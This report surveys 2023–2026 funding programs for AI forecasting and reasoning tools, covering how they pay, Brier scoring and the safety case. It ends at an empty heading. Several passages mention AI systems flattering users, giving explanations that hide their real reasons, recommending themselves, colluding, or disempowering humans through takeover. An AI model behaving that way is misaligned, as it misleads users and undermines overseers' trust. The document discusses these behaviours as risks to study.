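# Philanthropic and fellowship programs that fund AI tools for human reasoning

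## What these programs fund and how they pay for it

Between 2023 and 2026, a handful of foundations and nonprofits, including OpenAI's nonprofit arm, paid people to build *reasoning tools*, which are software that uses AI to help people forecast, check claims, weigh arguments or decide, alone or in groups. Some of these tools estimate the odds of future events or check a claim against its sources. Others help a few hundred strangers work out a rule they can all accept. People in the field often call the subject "AI for epistemics", where epistemics means how people and institutions form beliefs and how accurate those beliefs are.

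The sums are modest by the standards of the AI industry. The largest budget for a single call, $8–10 million, came from Coefficient Giving, the foundation known as Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Its main interest was *high-stakes decision-making*, meaning decisions with large effects on many people, especially those about *global catastrophic risks* such as an engineered pandemic or loss of control of AI. Other funders were initially interested in free speech or democratic participation but funded some fairly similar software.

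### What the tools do

Forecasting tools help produce or use estimates of what will happen. The Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* lists a past grant for an open-source bot with research tools that helps human forecasters reason better and predict more accurately. Other systems need no human forecaster. A user enters a question like those on public forecasting sites, and the software returns a probability. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* also covered the steps around a forecast, including question decomposition, in which software breaks something vague, such as the overall effect of a policy, into quantities that someone could measure and forecast.

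Tools for individual reasoning help one person judge a claim or an argument. For example, a fact tracer follows a claim back through its sources, and their sources, to its origin. Sextant, a project in the Cosmos Institute's *Announcing 80 New Cosmos Grantees*, shows whether several sources corroborate a claim, some contest it, or only one supports it.

Tools for collective decisions help a group find out what it agrees on. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) describes Collective Dialogues, a process for finding policies on chatbot behavior that people on opposing political sides would strongly support. AI drafted clauses, experts curated them, and participants could take a final vote. When OpenAI opened the program, it named Community Notes as an inspiration. That system works on a related principle, showing a note under a post on X only if raters who usually disagree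 agree that the note is helpful.

These families overlap. For example, Coefficient Giving wanted someone to build a "disagree-and-bet operationalizer", a combined forecasting and argument tool that would read a debate between two people and suggest bets they could make on their opposing views. The Future of Life Foundation (FLF), a nonprofit that also helps grantees start new organizations, has a broader goal, which it calls the *epistemic stack*. This is a set of layered tools that gather sources, map how claims relate and assess them.

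### Judgmental forecasting and the Brier score

Unlike the other two families, forecasting has a standard way to score results. Coefficient Giving was more confident in its plans for forecasting than in its plans for "sound reasoning" more generally, and it expected to fund more forecasting projects.

The forecasting is mostly *judgmental*, which means assigning probabilities to events that cannot be predicted from large structured datasets alone. Weather services and financial traders usually have such datasets, but someone estimating the chance of a nuclear war, or the effects of a technology nobody has used yet, does not and has to use judgment.

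A good judgmental forecaster needs to be both calibrated and informative. *Calibration* means that the stated probabilities match the frequencies, so roughly 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen. *Informativeness* means giving high probabilities to the events that do occur. A forecaster can be calibrated without being informative. Suppose ten out of twenty questions turn out "yes". Ann says 50% every time. Ben says 90% on ten questions, of which nine turn out "yes", and 10% on the other ten, of which one does. Both are perfectly calibrated, but Ben's forecasts are much more informative.

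The *Brier score* combines both qualities in one number. It is the average squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way, so anyone can get 0.25 by forecasting 0.5 on every question. Ann's score is 0.25, and Ben's is 0.09.

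The squaring also rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of an event is *p* but reports *f*. By the forecaster's own lights the expected score is

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The last term does not depend on the reported probability *f*, so the forecaster does best by setting *f* equal to *p*. Someone who believes the probability is 0.8 and reports 0.8 expects a score of 0.16, while reporting 1 would worsen the expected score to 0.20. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property *proper*.

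Scoring forecasts has two practical limits. Brier scores are only comparable between forecasters who answered the same questions, since a set of easy questions gives everyone a low score. Also, nobody can score a forecast until the event resolves. This is a problem for forecasts of rare catastrophes, and is part of why Coefficient Giving cared about breaking big questions into ones that resolve sooner. The usual human benchmark for AI systems is the *superforecaster*, a person whose past forecasts place them among the most accurate in large tournaments.

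### Ways of paying

A funder has to choose how much it wants to see before it pays, and each way of paying gives a different answer.

A *request for proposals* (RFP) is an open call in which a funder says what it wants and invites applications. The funder generally pays before the work is done, so it bears most of the risk that the project fails. When choosing whom to fund, it can inspect a plan, a budget and the applicant's record. Coefficient Giving first asked for a rough outline, and a grant investigator then questioned the more promising applicants before they finalized a budget. The funder expected typical grants to be $100,000 to $1 million over six months to two years.

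Funders can shift some of that risk back to grantees. The Foresight Institute may pay larger or longer grants in installments, with later payments contingent on progress. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) required each team receiving $100,000 to build a prototype, engage at least 500 participants, publish a report and release its code under an open-source license. The schedule allowed 14 weeks between selection and report. Such terms make it likely that grantees will deliver something, but do little to ensure that anyone will want it.

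In a fellowship, the funder pays for a person's time without specifying what they must build. The Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered stipends of $25,000 to $50,000 for 12 weeks, plus a shared office and expert advice. The foundation had to choose fellows before they had built anything, but it could then watch them work and invited them to present to potential funders, including itself, at the end. The stipend can therefore serve as a trial before anyone decides on a larger grant. The fellows also take some risk, since they give up a summer of other work with no promise of further funding.

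Funders of small grants also pay early, but they limit their risk by keeping each grant small. The Cosmos Institute's *Cosmos Grants* are typically $1,000 to $10,000, and recipients have 90 days to build a working prototype. The institute says in *Cosmos Grants Are Back* that anyone can apply and that it asks for no credentials. The money for one grant at the top of Coefficient Giving's range could fund a hundred people at $10,000 each. Most of those projects could fail without much loss, but $10,000 does not pay for much testing.

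In a prize competition, entrants do the work first, at their own expense, and the funder pays only for results it likes. FLF's *Lab leaks black holes and eggs epistemic case study*, a 2026 competition for AI-assisted methods of investigating hard questions, set aside about $200,000 for awards of $5,000 to $50,000. The competition's *Judging Criteria* include whether an entry does meaningfully better than an off-the-shelf AI research product on the same questions, which no funder can check in a proposal. Entrants may work for weeks and get nothing, which probably discourages people who need an income. FLF reduced this risk by offering early feedback on plans, and it estimated a 75% chance that a $50,000 winner would also get an offer of further funded work.

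A hackathon awards prizes for work done in a day or so. The funding platform Manifund ran the *AI for Epistemics Hackathon* with the AI research company Elicit. About 40 participants built nine projects in eight hours, and three winners split $10,000. Nobody risks much, but the judges see a demonstration of something that may not work for users.

The Forecasting Research Institute has received both a prize and grants from Open Philanthropy. The $75,000 prize was for its write-up of a 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk, which the foundation had not specifically funded. The foundation had separately recommended two grants totaling $6.3 million over three years for the institute's future research. Because the tournament was already over, the prize could at most encourage later work, whereas the grants could pay for it.

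### Outputs, use and effects

An *output* is something a project produces, such as a demo, a paper or a code repository. *Use* begins when someone outside the project relies on the output for their own task. An *effect on decisions* occurs when someone chooses differently because of the tool. Each is harder to observe than the one before, and funders' announcements are mostly about outputs.

The Cosmos Institute's account of its past grantees is typical of these programs. The institute reports that one grantee trained a language model to track how words change meaning over the decades, and that a major conference accepted the resulting paper. It also reports that another grantee's learning app reached number two on Product Hunt, a site where people vote on new products. The ranking suggests interest and perhaps some use, but neither result is evidence that anyone made a better decision.

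Even an accurate forecast may not help people decide what to do. Coefficient Giving gave the example of a candidate's chance of winning an election moving from 45% to 60%. The forecast may be excellent and the election important, but most people would have no reason to act differently. For government forecasting, FAS's *Collaborative Intelligence*, a set of proposals on crowd forecasting for national security, recommends a review process to assess how forecasts influenced decisions and their outcomes. A serious review would need a record of what officials intended to do before they saw the forecast, which few projects funded for 12 weeks or 90 days could collect.

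Funders rely on a *theory of change*, the chain of steps by which they expect a grant to produce its intended effect. Tereick (2024) announced Open Philanthropy's dedicated forecasting team in *New Grantmaking Program*. He wrote that the team was still exploring which theories of change were most plausible and would probably fund a variety of approaches.

Even proof that a funded project had an effect would not show how much the grant contributed. A grant's *counterfactual impact* is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it. If a commercial lab would have released an equivalent fact-checker three months later, the grant made the tool available three months sooner. Coefficient Giving used similar reasoning to choose its topics. It expected AI companies to reduce blatant fabrications for commercial reasons, so it looked for subtler failures that would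 not hurt sales, such as a model's tendency to flatter its users. Estimates of impact should also count harms, including *capability spillover*, which occurs when a project unintentionally makes AI systems more powerful in general.

Finding out how many of the strongest rejected teams built their tools anyway would be an inexpensive, if imperfect, way to estimate how much difference the support made to the selected teams. OpenAI chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and said that far more than ten were qualified. Mozilla Foundation's *Democracy x AI Cohort*, a 12-month program of coaching and mentorship for democracy projects, selected ten from 1,073 applications.

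### The main programs, 2023 to 2026

What a funder pays can differ from the budget it announced. Coefficient Giving said on 25 February 2026, less than three weeks after its call closed, that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and expected to support fewer projects than planned. The $1 million pool that FIRE (2025), a free-speech organization, announced with the Cosmos Institute includes computing credits as well as cash. The institute named 27 winners in *Introducing the First Cohort of AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* and 24 more in *AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners*. At $10,000 each, the 51 winners would have received $510,000.

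The best available count of FLF fellows is 30, a secondhand figure from a machine-written summary on Longterm Wiki. That would imply total stipends of between $750,000 and $1.5 million.

| Opened | Funder | Instrument | Announced sum | Money awarded | Latest status found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | OpenAI | Public-deliberation grants | $1 million (ten grants of $100,000) | $100,000 to each of ten teams | Teams' results and code published; further pilots planned (January 2024) |
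| Early 2024 | Open Philanthropy, later Coefficient Giving | Forecasting grants | No program budget in the launch post | No program total stated | Fund inactive since 30 March 2026; some forecasting grants continue through other funds |
| May 2025 | FIRE and Cosmos Institute | Small grants | $1 million in cash and computing credits | No total stated | Third round due to open in late June 2026 |
| July 2025 (start) | Future of Life Foundation | Fellowship | $25,000–50,000 per fellow | No total stated | Ended October 2025, according to Longterm Wiki |
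| By October 2025 | Foresight Institute | Small and medium grants | $4.5–5.5 million a year in total, with no separate figure for this call | No total stated for this call | Quarterly deadlines (October 2025) |
| By December 2025 | Coefficient Giving | RFP | $8–10 million | No total stated | Closed February 2026; fewer grants expected than announced |
| 2026 | FLF | Prize | About $200,000 | Over $200,000 | Awards announced by 1 October 2026 |
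| Undated | Manifund and Elicit | Hackathon | $10,000 | $10,000 among three winners | Finished |
| Undated | Mozilla Foundation | Incubator cohort | Not stated | Not stated | Ten projects chosen for 12 months of support |

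## Why funders describe the work as safety-relevant

Coefficient Giving and the Future of Life Foundation say that reasoning tools could help prevent a catastrophe. The foundation said its fellowship "could be decisive in averting existential risk", meaning the risk of human extinction or other permanent ruin of humanity's future. A good fact-checker would be useful even if AI posed no danger, and some funders have other reasons for their grants. The Cosmos Institute, for example, bases its case on personal autonomy.

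The argument has five premises:

1. AI will force people to make high-stakes decisions under time pressure.
2. Some of those people will make serious mistakes or fail to coordinate.
3. Better reasoning tools would prevent some of these failures.
4. The people making the decisions would use the tools.
5. Companies will not supply the tools in time without outside money.

If all five are true, a grant today reduces the risk of catastrophe. A funder does not have to be sure of any of them, because even a small chance of preventing a catastrophe could be worth a few million dollars.

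### Where the argument comes from

Lukas Finnveden set out much of the case in essays for Forethought, a research nonprofit that studies how society might handle very advanced AI. In *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), he wrote that most of the risk of an AI takeover comes from "unforced errors". Hardly anyone in power wants AI to take over, but he thinks many of them underestimate the risk. If he expected people to have well-calibrated beliefs about the risk, his probability of a takeover would fall by more than half. This is one person's judgment, and it assumes people's beliefs are accurate. A tool might improve those beliefs only slightly and so do much less good.

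Finnveden also argued that early work could have lasting effects. A society with poor methods for finding the truth will struggle to recognize better ones, so its problems can persist. People may also be more willing to support an impartial method before they know whether it will contradict them. For instance, a government might welcome a new independent AI forecasting service but resist one that had already predicted the failure of its main policy.

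Finnveden also suggested that AI should improve faster at "understanding" (such as forecasting, policy and strategy) than at "building" (such as coding, AI research and biological research). The hope is that people will foresee a technology's dangers before they have it. He thought funders could speed up one without the other because the work differs. Builders usually get quick feedback from experiments and can often use precise mathematical models. People trying to understand the world have to combine messy evidence from many fields and correct for political bias, so they would gain more from methods for judging claims that are hard to check. He suspected that this shift would be good but said he was not confident.

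Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) gave more weight to coordination. It recommended tools that help people understand what is happening, tools that help them reach and keep agreements, and tools that tackle specific dangers, for example by monitoring for new pathogens. Its main argument was that when AI is improving quickly, speeding up a protective tool by a few months could mean that it arrives before the danger it protects against. The paper suggested that around 30% of people working on existential risk should already focus on speeding up such tools.

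Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) described possible products based on this argument. One would let anyone get a superforecaster-level probability estimate as easily as they search the web. Another would monitor compliance with an agreement without revealing either side's secrets. Forethought warned in the series that humanity is improvising its way through AI development and might survive only by luck.

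These writings and the funders' announcements are not independent. Finnveden gave "substantial input" to Coefficient Giving's call for proposals. The Future of Life Institute Podcast introduced Oly Sourbut as a researcher at the Future of Life Foundation, and Forethought's author page for Sourbut lists Sourbut as a co-author of two of the design sketches. The agreement between the funders and the researchers is therefore only weak evidence that the argument is right.

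The careers organization 80,000 Hours makes a more cautious case. Qureshi's *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* draws extensively on Forethought's 2025 paper but recommends that perhaps a few hundred more people enter the field for now. Qureshi thought some of the work would have very little impact and some could do harm.

### Mistakes and races

Coefficient Giving's main worry is that decision-makers will make significant mistakes, possibly with catastrophic results. It expects people to face many high-stakes decisions about deploying AI, plausibly under heavy time pressure. It thinks mistakes are likely because the technology is unlike earlier ones and is changing at a disorienting pace. The decision-makers it has in mind are lawmakers, senior officials, and the scientists and executives who develop risky technologies at AI and biotech companies.

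Coefficient Giving is also concerned about the AI models that people already use. Lawyers, academics and policymakers increasingly rely on general-purpose models, so a subtle bias in one popular model could affect thousands of decisions. Coefficient Giving wants these models to be truth-oriented and to encourage good reasoning in their users. It hoped that public evaluations would push AI developers to compete on these qualities. This approach does not require anyone to adopt a new tool, but it works only if developers care about the evaluations.

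The Future of Life Foundation shares the worry about disoriented leaders but puts more weight on coordination. It hopes AI tools could "defuse race dynamics" and stop small, self-interested groups from exploiting larger, less organized ones. In a race, each AI company might prefer that everyone slow down, but none wants to slow down alone. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* suggests that solving this problem might be close to necessary for a safe transition to more powerful AI.

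The two concerns call for different tools. Suppose two companies are each about to release a dangerous model, and each expects the other to go ahead regardless. An accurate forecast of the danger might not change either company's decision, because both may already know about it. They need a way to make promises that the other side can check.

### Are the mistakes avoidable?

The first premise, that AI will force hurried decisions, is a forecast. Qureshi argues that AI could compress a century of progress into a decade, so people would have months to make decisions that once took years. If AI progresses more slowly, governments will have time to learn from small failures. The Future of Life Foundation says its tools would matter whether change is gradual or sudden. This may be true, but gradual change would also give companies and institutions more time to build the tools themselves, weakening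 the case for a grant now.

Plenty of evidence shows that people make terrible collective decisions. Qureshi's examples are the decades in which institutions ignored climate scientists, the poor response to early warnings about COVID-19, and wars that every side later regretted. However, the first two examples also raise a problem for the third premise, because people had the information and did not act on it. A more accurate warning may not help a minister who would lose an election by heeding it.

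Finnveden accepts part of this objection. He thinks political and self-serving incentives distort what people believe today, and that these incentives will not go away on their own. This is a serious problem for anyone who plans only to give leaders better information.

One reply is that some tools could change the incentives. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes a reliability tracker, which would show how often a public figure's factual claims, predictions and promises had held up. If enough voters and journalists used it, politicians would have more to lose by misleading people. Forethought compares lying to corruption. Where lying is common, people barely punish it, so liars benefit, but where it is rare, others notice and investigate. A good tool might help a society move from the first state to the second. However, a great many people would have to use and trust the tracker,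 and unreliable politicians would have strong reasons to attack it.

Another reply is that AI tools could help rivals coordinate. Qureshi cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that leaders often go to war because they have trouble sharing information or making reliable commitments. A trusted AI inspector could help with both, for example by examining a company's confidential records and telling a rival only whether the company had kept to an agreed limit.

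This addresses the incentive problem better, but the technology is less ready. Forethought says that the security needed for high-stakes automated negotiation is not possible today. An inspector also helps only parties who would accept an agreement if they could trust each other. A side that expects to win the race and thinks winning is worth the risk will not sign just because the agreement is easier to verify.

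### Would the right people use the tools?

Human forecasting is a discouraging precedent. Finnveden thinks many of its practices are useful, such as assigning probabilities to the questions that matter to a decision and tracking whose forecasts are accurate. Yet few institutions have adopted these practices. He guesses that forecasting skills help but don't let an outsider easily outcompete someone experienced in a profession, and that established professions change slowly.

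He expects AI forecasting to spread more easily. AI developers already measure performance numerically, so scoring a model's forecasts requires little cultural change. AI systems will also eventually have many other advantages over human experts, which will give institutions strong reasons to use them. For example, a ministry that ignored human forecasters might still buy an AI analyst that also drafts its briefings. However, it could still ignore the analyst's forecasts when they were inconvenient.

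Ordinary users may be even harder to reach. Forethought accepts that most people will not care enough to seek out tools that check what they read. It suggests building the tools into social media and browsers, or giving them to experts who pass on the benefits. Weather satellite data, for example, improves the forecasts many people get, though almost nobody looks at the data itself.

People might not trust even an accurate tool. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter asked whether people would trust the underlying models not to be subtly biased. The reply was that developers would partly find out as they went along, and that tests for bias would help. A follow-up comment was that such tests were important, but that half of the public might still think a perfectly fair system had a left-wing bias and the other half a right-wing one. The comment included a suggestion to build a new language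 model with fully public training data. Finnveden's proposal seems more likely to win over a skeptical public. He wants many institutions with different political affiliations to check the same system, so that people need to trust only one of them.

These problems may become relatively more important as AI improves. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* predicts that AI will do more of the work of building reasoning tools, so that computing power, trust and adoption become larger obstacles than development effort. A good forecasting system would be most valuable in a crisis, but officials would then have little time to learn to use it and come to trust it. Grants for trials inside institutions may therefore do more good than grants for more prototypes.

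### Would companies build them anyway?

Coefficient Giving expects AI forecasters to match or outperform top superforecasters soon. It thinks leading general models might reach that level before 2030 even without special training in forecasting. This weakens the case for funding a general-purpose forecasting bot, because the grant would provide at most a short head start if the next commercial model outperforms the bot.

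Finnveden recognized this problem in 2024 and gave two reasons why a project might soon become irrelevant. One is what AI researchers call the *bitter lesson*, the observation that methods using more computing power tend to overtake those that rely on human knowledge. The other is that companies with much larger budgets may want to build the same thing. For example, he advised funders to avoid general improvements to AI agents because companies already had huge incentives to make them.

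Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) adds that a grant may displace commercial investment. If a foundation pays for a tool, a startup that would have built it may do something else, and the tool arrives about when it would have anyway. Automation might also make today's work easy to repeat in a few years.

The usual reply is that markets have gaps and delays. Qureshi points out that researchers had proven the mRNA technology behind some COVID-19 vaccines by the mid-2000s, but the vaccines arrived only in late 2020. She also notes that traders will pay for forecasts that make them money, but there is less commercial demand for other forecasts or for help with ethical questions. Forethought's 2025 paper estimates that funders could speed up the most obviously profitable applications by only weeks or months, but some neglected ones by many months or years.

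The value of finishing a tool sooner depends on when it is needed. Suppose a grant makes a tool for verifying AI agreements available in June instead of December. The grant could matter a great deal if the crucial negotiations happen in September, but it makes no difference if they happen the following March. Funders cannot know these dates, which is a reason to prefer work that stays useful for longer. Forethought suggests collecting high-quality data, since this is likely to outlast software designed around one model.

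A missing tool does not prove a market failure. Elicit's *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?* says that many reasoning tools could be built with current AI. Elicit has an interest in this view because it sells an AI research tool, but Forethought also thinks that several useful applications are possible today. If they are right, either developers have overlooked these tools or not enough people want them. A grant would help in the first case, but in the second it might pay for something that nobody uses.

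### Capability spillover

Coefficient Giving considered whether its grants might make AI more powerful in general, either because grantees could produce useful training data or because their benchmarks could encourage developers to build more capable models. Qureshi adds that forecasting is closely related to planning, and that AI systems that excel at planning might be able to disempower humans.

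Coefficient Giving still expected the net effect to be positive, partly because its funding was relatively modest and the projects would focus on particular uses of AI rather than fundamental improvements to models. It also thought the tools would make models more transparent, better calibrated and more truthful, all of which it considers central to reducing catastrophic risk. Finally, it tried to define the call to avoid encouraging agentic or deceptive capabilities.

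The point about scale is convincing when applied to the overall speed of AI progress, since a few million dollars is tiny compared with the billions that companies are investing. But a small program will also have small benefits, so its size alone cannot show that the benefits exceed the harms. A better argument is that companies already spend heavily on general capabilities and much less on work such as measuring whether models flatter their users. An extra dollar should therefore make more difference to that work than to general capabilities.

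The argument is weaker for some of the projects Coefficient Giving wanted to fund. It invited proposals for systems that would automatically write and resolve large numbers of forecasting questions, partly to produce training data for AI forecasters. Whether such training is dangerous depends on how much of what a model learns from forecasting carries over to other tasks, and Coefficient Giving offered no measurement of that.

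Forethought recommends judging each application of AI separately. It thinks an automated negotiation tool would barely affect the speed of AI progress. The tool might speed up progress by adding to the hype and investment around AI, or slow it by drawing talented people away from other AI work. Tools that automate research could have larger effects, because methods developed for one field may help in others. For these, a funder should weigh the benefit of getting the tool earlier against the benefit of more time to prepare for advanced AI. Funders who value extra time highly will reject more of these projects.

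### Persuasion, misuse and over-reliance

A system that is good at explaining the truth may also be good at making falsehoods convincing. Finnveden therefore cares about how well AI can persuade people of true things compared with how well it can persuade them of anything. He cited an early test in which models were significantly better at persuading people of true things. This was encouraging, but later models might be different, and propaganda can work even if falsehoods are less persuasive than the truth, as long as they persuade people often enough.

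Qureshi generally responds to worries about misuse by saying that few people are truly malicious. She thinks most harmful decisions come from misunderstanding or failed cooperation, so better tools should prevent more harm than they cause. This is plausible for fact-checking but less reassuring for tools that could help someone seize power, since a handful of people could do enormous damage. She recognizes this danger and recommends making the tools widely available, so that no single group has a large advantage.

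Making coordination tools widely available also creates risks. Forethought warns that confidential coordination could help companies fix prices, criminals organize, conspirators plan a coup, and AI companies collude against everyone else. It therefore supports only carefully chosen, "defense-favoured" versions, and says it is not yet confident which versions those are.

Well-meaning users could also come to trust the tools too much. One of Forethought's biggest concerns is that tools could lead people away from the truth without anyone noticing. This is more likely in philosophy than in forecasting, because forecasts can eventually be checked against events. In philosophy, a tool trained to please its users might learn to give satisfying but wrong answers. Another danger is that an early, mediocre tool becomes so widely trusted that better ones cannot replace it, especially if it recommends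 itself.

Users might also get worse at thinking for themselves. Finnveden's earlier Forethought essay, *Project ideas*, notes that people have until now needed fairly accurate beliefs to gain influence. If they hand all their decisions to AI, they can keep their influence even if their own beliefs become less accurate. They might also ask AI assistants to shield them from views they find reprehensible, and so never discover that some of them were correct.

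The main safeguards are independent audits and more careful use. A 2024 conference paper listed by the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML) argues that people should treat an AI system's output as one reason among others, not as a replacement for their own judgment. This would keep them practiced at weighing evidence. The paper concedes that this approach is demanding. It would be especially hard for an official who turned to the tool because they had no time to think the problem through.

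### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in the following table are guesses, and no funder has endorsed them. They assume a foundation spends $10 million on reasoning tools, and they concern a single future decision about AI. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The last column shows the final result if the step in that row takes its lowest or highest value and the others stay at their central guesses.

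| Step | Central guess | Possible range | Chance of preventing a serious mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hurried, high-stakes decision arises | 80% | 50–95% | 0.030–0.057% |
| Decision-makers would get it seriously wrong without the tools | 30% | 10–60% | 0.016–0.096% |
| Using a good tool would prevent the mistake | 20% | 5–50% | 0.012–0.120% |
| Decision-makers use the tool | 10% | 2–40% | 0.010–0.192% |
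| No equivalent would have been available in time without the grant | 10% | 1–50% | 0.005–0.240% |

With the central guesses, the chance that the grants prevent a serious mistake is

0.8 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00048,

or about 1 in 2,100. At $10 million, this works out at roughly $21 billion for each serious mistake prevented. That would be excellent value if the mistake led to a global catastrophe, but terrible value if it led to a badly drafted regulation.

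The calculation multiplies the steps together, so the result depends most on the steps with the widest plausible ranges. The widest is the chance that no equivalent tool would have been available otherwise, which changes the result by a factor of 50. It might be 1% for a general forecasting bot that AI companies are about to overtake, and 50% for a verification tool that nobody else is building. The chance that decision-makers use the tool comes second, with a factor of 20. The first two steps matter less for choosing between grants because they are about the same for every tool.

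The ranges are too wide for the argument alone to show whether the grants are worthwhile. The chance of preventing a mistake would be 1 in 2 million if every step took its lowest value, and about 1 in 18 if every step took its highest. The highest values are also unlikely to occur together. For example, faster AI progress makes hurried mistakes more likely but leaves less time to adopt the tools.

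The calculation also leaves out the harms. If the grants had a 1 in 2,100 chance of causing an equally serious mistake, through spillover, misuse or over-reliance, they would do no good on average. Funding neglected tools does not necessarily avoid these harms. Companies may be slow to build confidential coordination tools, which would make a grant more valuable, but the same tools could help people plan a coup.

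## Coefficient Giving's call for AI forecasting and reasoning tools

Coefficient Giving funded forecasting for years before it called for AI tools. Under its old name, Open Philanthropy, it gave $5.5 million in 2022 to Metaculus, a website where people post forecasts, according to a copy of the grant record in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus*. It also supported the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), co-founded by Philip Tetlock, whose research made superforecasters famous. These early grants mostly supported human forecasters. The foundation hoped the open call would get AI to do more of the work, but it closed the fund behind the call less than two months after the deadline.

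### The forecasting program

Until 2023, the foundation's AI governance team handled forecasting grants. Tereick joined in August 2023 to lead the work. When he announced a dedicated program on 19 February 2024, he and Javier Prieto were the only team members. They wanted more decision-makers to use forecasting, and accurate forecasts on questions that could change what those people did. They also planned to keep funding forecasting research and the wider forecasting community, because they thought useful forecasts depended on both.

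Open Philanthropy closed a separate call on 3 May 2024 after making $2 million in grants. The call, *RFP on studying and forecasting the real-world impacts of systems*, invited research on what systems built from large language models, the technology behind chatbots, could do within a few years. Experts disagreed about this, and the foundation thought the right approach to policy and safety depended on the answer. It suggested randomized trials of whether AI makes workers more productive, polls with proper random sampling, and interviews with people who deploy AI agents. One grant funded an expert panel to forecast AI's capabilities and economic effects.

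That call mostly paid people to study AI, but the foundation was also starting to fund AI that forecasts. It gave Mantic $610,000 to make language models better at forecasting and apply that ability to AI governance, according to Open Philanthropy's *Mantic AI forecasting research*. FutureSearch received $356,000 in May 2025 to automate the writing of forecasting questions and make the results free to the public, according to Longterm Wiki's *FutureSearch*. Open Philanthropy's *Sage software tools for forecasting* describes a third grant of $550,000 for software such as Fatebook, an app for recording predictions.

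### The two areas of the call

The new call, "AI for Forecasting and Sound Reasoning", was open by late 2025. In the forecasting half, Coefficient Giving wanted forecasts that were more accurate or more relevant to important decisions. For example, a forecast of emissions under a particular carbon tax would be relevant to a minister deciding whether to adopt it.

The foundation listed several kinds of forecasting project:

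- **AI forecasters** return a probability or, in more ambitious versions, a full model showing how different quantities affect each other.
- **Model builders** turn a verbal explanation into a quantitative model that other people can inspect. An existing example is SquiggleAI, which writes small programs for estimating uncertain quantities.
- **Scenario tools** describe possible futures in detail and suggest events or decision points to include. They might also simulate a scenario as a wargame, though the foundation was unsure whether current AI could do this coherently.
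- **Question generators** write new questions for training and testing AI forecasters, since public sites have a limited supply and many of their questions have already resolved.
- **Rationale writers** explain the reasoning behind a forecast, because a good track record is often not enough to convince a decision-maker.
- **Question decomposers** break a vague question into parts that someone can forecast.

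Coefficient Giving was less interested in new tests of forecasting accuracy than in ways to test whether forecasting tools produced relevant questions and answers. It said that applicants proposing new accuracy tests would need a strong case for improving on existing ones, such as FRI's ForecastBench.

Tests of AI models were a much larger part of the plan in the sound reasoning half. One proposed line of research would measure how much better informed people are after talking to a model. Another would check whether models are consistent, for example by wording the same political question in two ways and comparing the answers. The foundation also wanted to know whether models revise their answers appropriately when given a good counterargument, and whether they can describe both sides of a controversy fairly.

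The call suggested a test of whether a model's explanations give the real reasons for its recommendations. Suppose a model recommends rejecting a loan application and cites the applicant's short time in their current job. A researcher changes that detail to ten years and leaves everything else the same. If the model still recommends rejection, the cited reason was probably not the real one. This matters to an official who relies on the explanation to decide whether to trust the advice.

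Coefficient Giving wanted researchers to publish such results somewhere accessible and to keep testing new models. It would also consider projects that only collected and communicated existing results. Besides tests, it wanted fact-checkers, tools that find weaknesses in an argument, and tools that apply the idea behind Community Notes outside social media.

Coefficient Giving was less certain about the sound reasoning half of the call, and said it would not be surprised if some of the best projects it funded were missing from its list of examples. This is a sensible reason to hold an open call, since applicants may know about problems the funder has overlooked. But it also means the funder had no settled view of what success in sound reasoning would look like.

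### The selection rules

The first stage of the application required a description of up to 300 words, and Coefficient Giving suggested spending no more than four hours on the form. The foundation accepted proposals from anywhere in the world and encouraged people without traditional academic credentials to apply. Applicants could submit several proposals, preferably no more than three. The foundation aimed to reply within six to eight weeks but did not plan to give feedback on most rejected proposals.

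Companies and individuals could apply, but their projects had to meet a higher standard than those of nonprofits. The foundation did not explain this preference in the call, but in its 2024 call on the impacts of language models, the foundation, then called Open Philanthropy, said that grants to companies were legally and logistically harder to make. Another possible reason is that investors may fund promising companies anyway. The disadvantage is that the rule makes it harder to fund startups, which have strong reasons to find out what users want and employ some of the best software builders.

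The foundation judged projects mainly on how likely they were to succeed and how much they could improve high-stakes decisions if they did. To assess the likelihood of success, it looked for a realistic plan and budget, relevant experience, and evidence that similar approaches had worked. Relevant experience could include machine learning research, work on a forecasting platform, or building widely used apps.

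For the second, applicants could explain why their approach was better than existing ones, show that they had worked with high-stakes decision-makers or that such people wanted the project, and describe how it could reduce global catastrophic risks. Coefficient Giving said that successful applications would not need to meet all of these conditions, especially the last two. It expected only a minority of projects to focus directly on catastrophic risks.

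I think it was reasonable for Coefficient Giving not to require a focus on catastrophe. A good fact-checking tool should work on most subjects, and someone who has spent ten years building one may never have thought about AI risk. Making evidence of demand optional seems more like a mistake.

 

Several earlier forecasting projects had struggled to find users in positions of power. Even a short letter from one interested ministry or company would have helped show that someone other than a tool's builders wanted it.

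### How many grants the budget allowed

Coefficient Giving did not say how many projects it expected to fund. Its budget of $8–10 million would pay for anywhere from eight grants of $1 million to 100 grants of $100,000. The earlier grants to Mantic, FutureSearch and Sage, which average about $505,000, are a better guide because all three paid for the kind of work the call covered.

| Average grant | Grants from $8 million | Grants from $10 million |
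|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 80 | 100 |
| $505,000 | 16 | 20 |
| $1 million | 8 | 10 |

The most plausible reading of the original plan therefore seems to be about 16 to 20 grants, which a small team could also have managed.

The forecasting team planned to spend most of its grantmaking time on the call until the end of January 2026. A commenter on a later forum post put the Forecasting Fund's total grants for 2025 at $15.9 million. If that figure is right, the call's budget was between half and two-thirds of that year's total.

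### The closure

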